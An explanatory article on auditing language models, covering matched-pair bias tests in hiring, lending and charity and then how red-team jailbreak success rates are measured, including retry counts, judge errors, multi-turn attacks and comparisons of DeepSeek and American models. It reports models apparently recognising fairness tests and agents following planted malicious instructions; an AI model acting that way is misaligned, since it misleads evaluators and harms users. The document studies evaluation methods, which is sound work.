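Hiring records rarely show whether two groups of applicants were equally qualified. In a *matched-pair audit*, the auditor avoids this problem by submitting invented applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Differences in qualifications therefore can't explain a difference in the answers.

Social scientists first used the method on employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest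 US companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses, so a study of different companies could have found a very different gap.

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers testing employers had to vary the résumés and randomly assign names to even out the differences. A language model that handles each request separately has no memory of the previous one, so an auditor can submit exactly the same résumé under every name.

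The auditor still has to choose which names, profiles, jobs and question formats will represent the real world. Names are a weak signal of race and also suggest social class. The design also measures only the effect of changing the name. A matched-pair audit of Duke Power would have found nothing wrong with the diploma requirement, because the two applicants in each pair would have had the same education.

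### Eight versions of each teacher

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) shows what a matched-pair design adds to an ordinary comparison of selection rates. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each résumé and interview transcript and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

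Comparing selection rates among the real applicants gave no clear answer. If only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants at the highest rate, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. Even a clear gap could have reflected real differences between the applicants.

The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, changing names, pronouns and other clues. They ran these through eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow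 anti-discrimination rules, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

### Penalties in some studies, advantages in others

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), from the same year, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about race. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that convert texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They added 80 names to real résumés and ranked the résumés for jobs in nine occupations. Their university, the University of Washington, reported that the models favored white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never favored Black men's names over white men's.

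The 85% is the share of statistical tests in which white names did significantly better, not the size of their advantage. Black names did significantly better in 8.6% of tests. The study had about 9 million data points, so even a small gap could be significant. It also reports the size of some gaps. With one model, white names had an advantage of about 10% among the top-ranked tenth of candidates for accounting and auditing jobs.

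Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalyzed part of these data to show how much the gap varied. For one model, GritLM, they compared white men's names with Black men's and counted the top 50 candidates in each ranking as selected. The impact ratio averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. It fell below the four-fifths threshold in 55% of the rankings and below a threshold of 0.67 in 21%.

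Zero is the wrong baseline for both percentages. The ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so it also captures rankings that favored Black men and differences that arose by chance. If each group had 50 candidates and the model picked 50 of the 100 at random, the ratio would fall below 0.80 about 32% of the time and to 0.67 or lower about 7% of the time. The observed figures are well above these, so the data still suggest that the names mattered, but taking 55% as the rate of discrimination would include many differences due to chance.

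Results in other studies depended on combinations of traits. An, Huang and colleagues (2024; published 2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a large randomized experiment on résumé scoring. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, reports that the leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. An auditor who compared all Black names with all white ones could miss this, because a gain for Black women would offset the loss for Black men. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the gaps as mild, at 1% to 2%.

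In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found significant bias against men in seven of ten models, counting any model that showed such bias in at least one industry. In a lending experiment described in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, researchers at Lehigh University and Babson College changed the race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

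In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the advantage for women and minorities comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct a model's biases. This could help explain why models that only match texts behaved differently from chatbots. But it can't explain all the differences in results, because studies of GPT-3.5 alone have found gaps in both directions.

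### Adding the employer's name

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the usual prompts contained too little detail. They started with two existing tests, one of which used real résumés from IT workers, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With these simple prompts, the gaps between Black and white candidates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

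They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's page made little difference.

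Small changes to the instructions could also remove the gap and bring it back. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, they showed no measurable racial gap with Meta's details. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in that test, leaving too few acceptances to show a gap, so they had to replace it with an older version.

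Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. An auditor who read the explanations without comparing the pairs would have missed these changes.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added membership in an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either for a historically Black college, such as Howard, or for a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. Some models favored the candidates from the Black colleges. A college can signal more than race, but the researchers had separate evidence that race was involved. They had used unrelated text to find directions in the models' internal activations that distinguished race and gender. Setting each activation to the midpoint along those directions reduced the college gap and kept the gaps in all their tests below 2.5 points.

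These prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models are now more than a year old, so the 12-point gap is a poor estimate of what a current hiring system does. But it does show that a model with no gap on a bare prompt may have one once an employer fills in the details.

### One applicant at a time, or several together

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposes that the conflicting results come from how auditors ask the question. The study used requests for charity instead of job applications. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and paired each with names signaling four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, which produced 600 appeals. In three separate tasks, fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among the people asking.

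When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, though that could be chance, and there was no detectable gap for Black claimants. The clearest reversal was for Asian claimants, and all the effects were small. The reason for the need mattered far more than the name. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused it.

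Lukk's list of earlier studies shows that the difference between formats can't be the whole explanation. Four of those studies had models rate one candidate at a time. One of the four found an advantage for women and minorities, and the other three found a penalty. The four also used different résumés, names and prompts, any of which could have affected the results.

### 40,726 requests, 36 comparisons

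Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 invented profiles in each field, each under 40 names covering the same four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They sent 40,726 requests in all to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked lists of four, with ties allowed.

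The researchers had planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and of women's names with men's, across three fields and three formats. About two of the 36 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone, so they applied a stricter standard to the whole set, and none of the comparisons met it.

In hiring, a Black name raised the rating by 0.047 points, about half Lukk's figure. That is equivalent to one extra point for about one application in 21. The models shortlisted 56% of applications overall, and the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

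The lending ratings are harder to dismiss. A Black name added 0.045 points (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074, p ≈ 0.003). With 36 comparisons in the set, a lone result needs a p-value below about 0.0014 to count as significant, so this one falls short. It would have passed if the researchers had treated the 12 rating comparisons as a separate set, which would have raised the limit to about 0.004. They fixed the set of 36 in advance, so they didn't choose it to get this answer. But together, the hiring and lending results fit a small ratings advantage for Black names better than no effect, as Vohra and Ravikiran partly concede.

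A study that reports no effect has to show that it could have detected one. The researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish these from zero. Because the effects in dispute are about this small, the researchers added 12,000 ranked job applications, which ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places.

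This is a good result about Black applicants but a weaker test of Lukk's finding, which was a ranking penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. For Asian names in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate of the difference between formats has a margin of about 0.27 standard deviations either way, so it can't rule out the reversal of about 0.1 that Lukk reported. They also allowed ties, whereas Lukk had models rank the appeals, and forcing a model to separate equal candidates may bring out preferences that ties conceal. When they ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models, the results leaned the same way as Lukk's in both formats but were too imprecise to confirm them.

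Their prompts were also minimal. In Karvonen and Marks's tests of older models, the gap nearly disappeared only with minimal prompts, so current models might still show a gap when the prompt describes a real employer.

### Two gaps the auditors made themselves

The largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order of the list. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so position mattered about as much as any name, and perhaps more.

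Position didn't distort the comparison between groups, because each group appeared in each position equally often. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would have reported a racial gap caused by order alone. An employer's system may not balance the order this way. If it lists applicants alphabetically or by time of arrival, the first applicant listed has the advantage.

The second gap appeared when the researchers checked whether rewording the instructions changed the ratings. Under one new wording, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names, a gap seven times the size of the original hiring effect and in the opposite direction. A reader who saw only this figure would have concluded that a trivial change in wording makes models discriminate.

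The cause was the schedule that assigned names to applications. It gave each application only some of the names, and the weaker applications happened to get more of the Black names. Under the original wording, the applications that now had Black names averaged 2.96 points, and those that now had white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by −0.01, plus or minus about 0.07. They then reran the test with every application assigned equally to each group, and again found almost no effect.

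The smaller set of names and applications used for this check was not balanced, although the full set was. The check therefore compared unequal applicants, which is the problem a matched-pair design is meant to remove. An auditor who reports results for part of a sample needs to check the balance again in that part.

### Models that recognize the test

Four identical résumés under four names look like a test of bias, so a model may respond to them differently than it would in ordinary work. Lukk found signs of this when models divided money among appeals. When the appeals were identical except for names that signaled different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the appeals also described different situations, making the comparison less obvious, it split the money equally in only 2% of cases. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 out of $10,000.

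Lukk suggests that the models may have detected an audit, or responded to prompts that resembled bias tests from their training. But people who differ only in name should get the same amount, so the models may have split equally because that is the right answer. Lukk counters that the models did not split equally when identical people gave different reasons for needing help. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the reason someone needs help is relevant to a charity and their name isn't.

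Vohra and Ravikiran ran a better comparison. Some of their lists contained identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, details that no developer would have trained a model to ignore for fairness. They also made placebo lists, in which the applications varied in quality but all the names came from one group. They then showed each model the request it had received and asked what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and then as an open-ended one.

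| List of four applications | Lists on which models gave only ties | Called a fairness test, from a choice of answers | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, names from four groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
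| Applications of varying quality, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models treated a hobby exactly as they treated race, so the ties are not specific to protected groups. But the models also identified the hobby lists as fairness tests, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from recognizing a test or from giving identical applications the same rank. Either way, a list of identical applications can't measure preferences between groups, because every answer is a tie.

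The last two columns show how much the way models are asked about recognition can change their answers. When the options included a fairness test, the models chose it for 74% of the placebo lists, which contained no racial contrast, so the 70% for the disguised lists mostly reflects the options offered. When the models used their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised lists as fairness tests, and none of the applications they had rated one at a time. This makes recognition a less likely explanation for the small gaps in those formats. It isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about a request may differ from what affected its answer.

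### When nothing changes and the answer still does

A language model can give two answers to the same request, and an auditor who compares one answer per name may mistake this for an effect of the name. Suppose that a model approves a case with probability 0.9. Two identical submissions disagree when it approves the first and rejects the second, or the reverse, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

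The noise floor is therefore 18%. An auditor who changed the name and saw 18% of decisions flip would have found no sign of an effect. But comparing the flip rate with the floor is not a reliable way to tell bias from fairness. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 pairs when the model approves the first version with probability 0.9 and the second with various probabilities.

| Chance of approval, second version | Only the first approved | Only the second approved | All flips | Net difference |
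|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 100 fewer approvals |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 more approvals |

In the last row the new name raises the chance of approval by 10 points, yet the flip rate falls well below the floor. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general rule for a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average of the two versions' noise floors + (difference in approval probability)²

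In the second row, the floors of 18% and 32% average 25%, and the 10-point effect adds only 1 point to that. Flip rates are a poor way to detect small biases because they rise with the square of the effect. The net difference in the last column detects them much better, since random flips tend to cancel while a consistent bias adds up. Measuring it takes only one answer per version if there are enough cases, though opposite effects on different cases can still cancel.

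Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for AI agents, meaning how often their decisions differ when nothing in the input changes. The agents handled invented patients in stages, from triage to prescribing and writing up the case. The researchers ran each of 16 patients through the same agent ten times and recorded six yes-or-no actions. Two runs on the same patient disagreed on an action 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

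An average floor can also be misleading. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. An audit with more borderline patients will have a higher floor, even with the same agent.

A small pilot shows how easily noise could be mistaken for a disparity. For four patients, the researchers changed a one-line description and compared the resulting actions with those for the original. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5 of 24. The researchers do not claim to have found a disparity, and they later discovered that someone had reworded one of the original prompts, so the comparison was flawed.

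Auditors can reduce the noise by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but answers from a model run by an outside company still differed 2.3% of the time. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate the effect of a name. If changing the name lowers the probability that a model would otherwise approve a case from 51% to 49%, the decision at zero could change from always approving to never approving. An auditor should therefore use the same temperature as the deployed system.

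Noise may also account for part of the increase that Lukk found when the test was less obvious. The $36 and $121 are averages of absolute gaps, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel. Unless a model gives everyone the same amount, some gap between groups will appear by chance. If a model saw 120 appeals from each group, and its payments varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance would produce an average absolute gap of about $50 between two groups. Placebo lists like Vohra and Ravikiran's would show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

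### Fishing tournaments and name tags

Most of these studies concern jobs, loans or medical care, although people increasingly use AI agents for ordinary errands. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore took their situations from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies Americans' daily activities. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender and political ideology, making 804 pairings, and had GPT-5.4 write a choice between two reasonable actions for each pairing.

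GPT-5.4 then made the choice as 20 different characters from each group. The groups differed significantly in 506 cases, covering all 17 of the survey's categories. For example, only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character with other political views did. All the non-binary characters at one event made their own name tags instead of taking a printed one. In almost half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice.

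The researchers found significant differences in 506 of 804 everyday situations (63%), but this figure can't show how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for cases. If a situation produced no significant difference, they could have the model write a new one up to three times, and they didn't adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. With four tries at a 5% test, chance alone would produce a "significant" case for up to 19% of the 804, or about 150. The findings are clearly more than chance, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in a similar order in over 90% of the 306 cases the researchers retested.

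Unlike a name swap on a résumé, this experiment asks the model to act as a member of a group, so the results show how it portrays that group. This matters for companies that use models to simulate customers or voters. An assistant that books a restaurant for a real person might make similar assumptions about them, but Alexander and colleagues didn't test that.

After finding so many cases, the researchers asked 500 US adults which ones most deserved review. The size of the gap predicted people's priorities only for political ideology, and the category of activity explained just 6% of the variation. People were more concerned when the stakes were high or when everyone in a group acted alike. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed, so a popular vote is a risky way to choose what an audit should cover.

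## Red-team tests: rates from prompts chosen to cause failure

A red team tries to make an AI system fail, whereas an auditor running a matched-pair experiment tries to treat every case alike. The team's members, who may be people or AI models, write requests meant to draw out behavior the developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. Red teaming began as a search for problems to fix. If a red-teamer gets a chatbot to write working malware, the developer has to deal with it whether it took one attempt or a thousand.

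Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of red-team statistics. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a system never fails in that way, however many prompts the team tried and however unusual the prompt that caused it. But the team must correctly judge that the response was a failure and record which version and safeguards it tested. Finding no failures proves much less, because a red team tries only what its members think of.

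An *attack success rate* is usually the share of harmful requests for which a judge decided that the red team got the unwanted behavior, not the share of attacks that worked. Companies and governments use these rates to rank models. But the team picked its prompts because they might work, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that the system misbehaves in 60% of conversations. A more skillful team would also get a higher rate from the same system.

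### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate and ask what it is an estimate of. In their framework, three things define the estimand:

- a success criterion, which settles whether a given response to a given request counts as undesirable;
- a distribution of harmful goals, meaning the range of requests that matter and how much weight each gets;
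- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what access they have and how many tries they get.

The estimand is then the probability that an attack succeeds, by that criterion and under those conditions, on a goal drawn from that distribution. In practice, a test uses a judge to approximate the criterion and a list of prompts to approximate the distribution.

Two rates are worth comparing if their estimands are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if the rates are valid measurements of those estimands. The first requirement rules out comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of whatever the test measures, but it doesn't help meet either requirement.

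### One try or 392

One study in the paper reported that its new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method. But the researchers had collected 392 responses to each request with the new method, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The older method got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, then

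chance of at least one success in 392 tries = 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

A request that works once in a hundred tries counts as a near-certain success under one method and a near-certain failure under the other.

An auditor can't convert a single-try rate into a many-try rate without knowing how success varies between requests. Suppose 20% of single tries succeed. If 20 of every 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the share that succeed at least once in 49 tries is still 20%. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, that share is almost 100%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 themselves, the single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate over 49 tries varied much more.

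They also took 160 plain requests from another study, which had compared 17 attack methods. That study reported a rate of 31% for one version of Llama 2 when each request was sent once, without any attack. With 50 tries, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. The 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable because the judges weren't identical, but much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may come from the number of tries.

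Both ways of counting are valid. Someone who can retry freely and recognize a good answer can use the best of many responses, so the rate over many tries matters more for them. The single-try rate is more relevant to an employee who asks a foolish question once, or to a service that bans accounts after a few forbidden requests.

### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

The 160 requests were written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. Yet one of the "adult content" requests asked for tips on using dating apps. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests on the first try, which suggests that either the models were very unsafe or the requests were very mild.

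The study reported success rates above 80% for political activities on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline, and two plainly allowed. A model that complied with eight of the ten would have a reported rate of 80%, but its true rate depends on what the policy forbids. If only clear violations count, the true rate is at most 10% and could be zero. If borderline cases count too, it is between 60% and 80%.

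### When the judge is wrong

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing real failures and counting acceptable responses as failures. If *α* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches) × *α* + (share of acceptable responses it wrongly counts) × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate and the judge is equally accurate on both but makes a different mix of mistakes on each.

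| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Acceptable responses it wrongly counts | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the whole gap comes from the judge's errors. An auditor who knows both of the judge's error rates for a system can correct the measured rate by subtracting the judge's false positive rate, then dividing by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For System A, (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50. This requires people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system separately, which published studies rarely do. In one real case, the developers of an attack noticed that their judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but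 seldom made that mistake with other models.

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If 2% of responses are failures, a judge that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other responses gives a measured failure rate of 6.7%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found such effects with judges that researchers use in practice. The team ran one attack on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. Wan also labeled every response by hand. Six judges put the two models' attack success rates within a percentage point of each other, as Wan's labels did. The other two disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

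| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, part of a widely used set of red-team tests, missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks that Wan had found for Llama 3. Most were requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool made the opposite mistake, flagging 34 Llama 3 responses that Wan had considered acceptable. At least 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The tool scores a response without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

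Overall accuracy would have hidden this. OpenAI's tool agreed with Wan on 92% of the responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. Only 13 of the tool's 58 flags matched one of Wan's. Wan's labels are one person's opinion, so they aren't ground truth either, but the two rankings couldn't both be right under any set of labels.

A second attack worked far better than the first with all eight judges, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. Small success rates could also depend on the cutoff. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

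### DeepSeek and its rivals

The most widely reported red-team figure of recent years is probably the 100% attack success rate for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, published it at the end of January 2025. The researchers drew 50 harmful behaviors at random from the 400 in HarmBench, and an automated program searched for a way to elicit each one. Cisco counted a success if the program found a way, so the rate depends on how long the program kept trying. Cisco didn't report that in its post, although it put the cost of the whole assessment at under $50. Fortune (2025) was not quite accurate in reporting that the model had "failed every single test" when the researchers bombarded it with 50 common trick questions.

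The comparison systems were five American models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the others. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* attributes the 36% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism attributes the 96% to Meta's Llama 3.1.

With 50 behaviors, each behavior counts for two percentage points. R1's 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%, and Llama's 48 out of 50 is statistically indistinguishable from it. The gap between o1 (13 of 50) and Claude (18 of 50) could easily be chance too, but the gap between o1 and R1 is too large for that. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened the model's safeguards, but the test can't support this, because Llama did almost as badly and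 its developer had a far larger budget.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the US government's own comparison, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of "overtly malicious" requests when the testers used a common attack technique, compared with 8% for the American models. No plausible judge error would remove that gap, but it concerns only one technique. Developers who have blocked a well-known attack will do well on a test of that attack, so the 8% may be a poor guide to how their models handle attacks they haven't seen. The center also found that software agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted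 in their work, though readers need the underlying rates to interpret that ratio.

Test conditions can affect a failure rate more than the choice of model does. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, covers DeepSeek's later V4 Pro. The model blocked every dangerous request that the testers made directly, but attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. An audit of this model could accurately report a failure rate of 0% or close to 100%, depending on whether it used direct requests or attacks.

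In 2026, CAISI evaluated V4 Pro's capabilities but didn't repeat the attack test. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, found it potentially more robust to attack than the other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI adds that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A low attack success rate therefore offers less protection with a downloadable model than with one kept on its developer's servers. When CAISI tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for political censorship, it warned readers not to compare the scores with those in the DeepSeek report because it had since added questions to the test.

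Cisco's follow-up study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), is much larger. It sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models that their developers don't release for download. It also ran longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the answers.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
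| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 15 on single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversations, at 7.9%. All three Amazon models did better in conversations than on single prompts. One xAI model's conversation rate was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, so a model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested.

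The conversation figures are less precise than they look. The 6,986 attacks were spread over 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. For GPT-5.4, the margin of error is about 4 points either way if every attack is treated as independent, and about 9 points if only conversations are. Unless the attackers pursued the same goals in both tests, the difference between the columns reflects both their persistence and differences in what they asked for. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

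### What a refusal does to the rate

In all these tests a refusal counts as a success for the model, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts refusals separately. For its August 2025 audit, it took ten false claims circulating online and put each one to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. A third of the 300 responses were therefore to prompts of the last kind.

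| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline was that the rate of false information had nearly doubled. That is correct as a share of all prompts, which is the right measure for someone worried about how much falsehood the chatbots produce. But the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, and they debunked more claims than before. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%. The two audits tested different claims, so part of either increase may come from harder claims. The rate for each chatbot is based on 30 prompts about ten claims, which is too few to rank chatbots with similar rates.

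### Questions that a model has already failed

Red-teamers often keep the prompts that worked and use them again on the next model. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. If models A and B each fail 5% of easy questions, and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made of questions that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 95%. Even A may score higher on a second run if some of its failures were due to chance.

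Google researchers used this kind of selection in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Because the exam concentrates on known trouble spots, the remaining 2% to 4% doesn't estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures.

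The exam is more informative about consistency. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. This scoring is the opposite of that in the 392-try study, where one success was enough. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would be right five times in a row 86% of the time. People who rely on a model every day have reason to want the stricter count.

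The choice of tests can also make a model look better than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a set of tests CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, it performed like a model released eight months earlier.

### Who does the attacking

Testers find the failures they know how to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, argues that red teaming needs human judgment and subject expertise, and describes work with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. Such collaboration seems unusual, since none of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

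Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that faces strong prejudice in hiring and even dating. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice, often by drawing on their own experiences. One participant, a private tutor, built a scenario from the way parents talk about tutors from such universities. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous, which gives a success rate of 63%, or 76% without the ambiguous cases.

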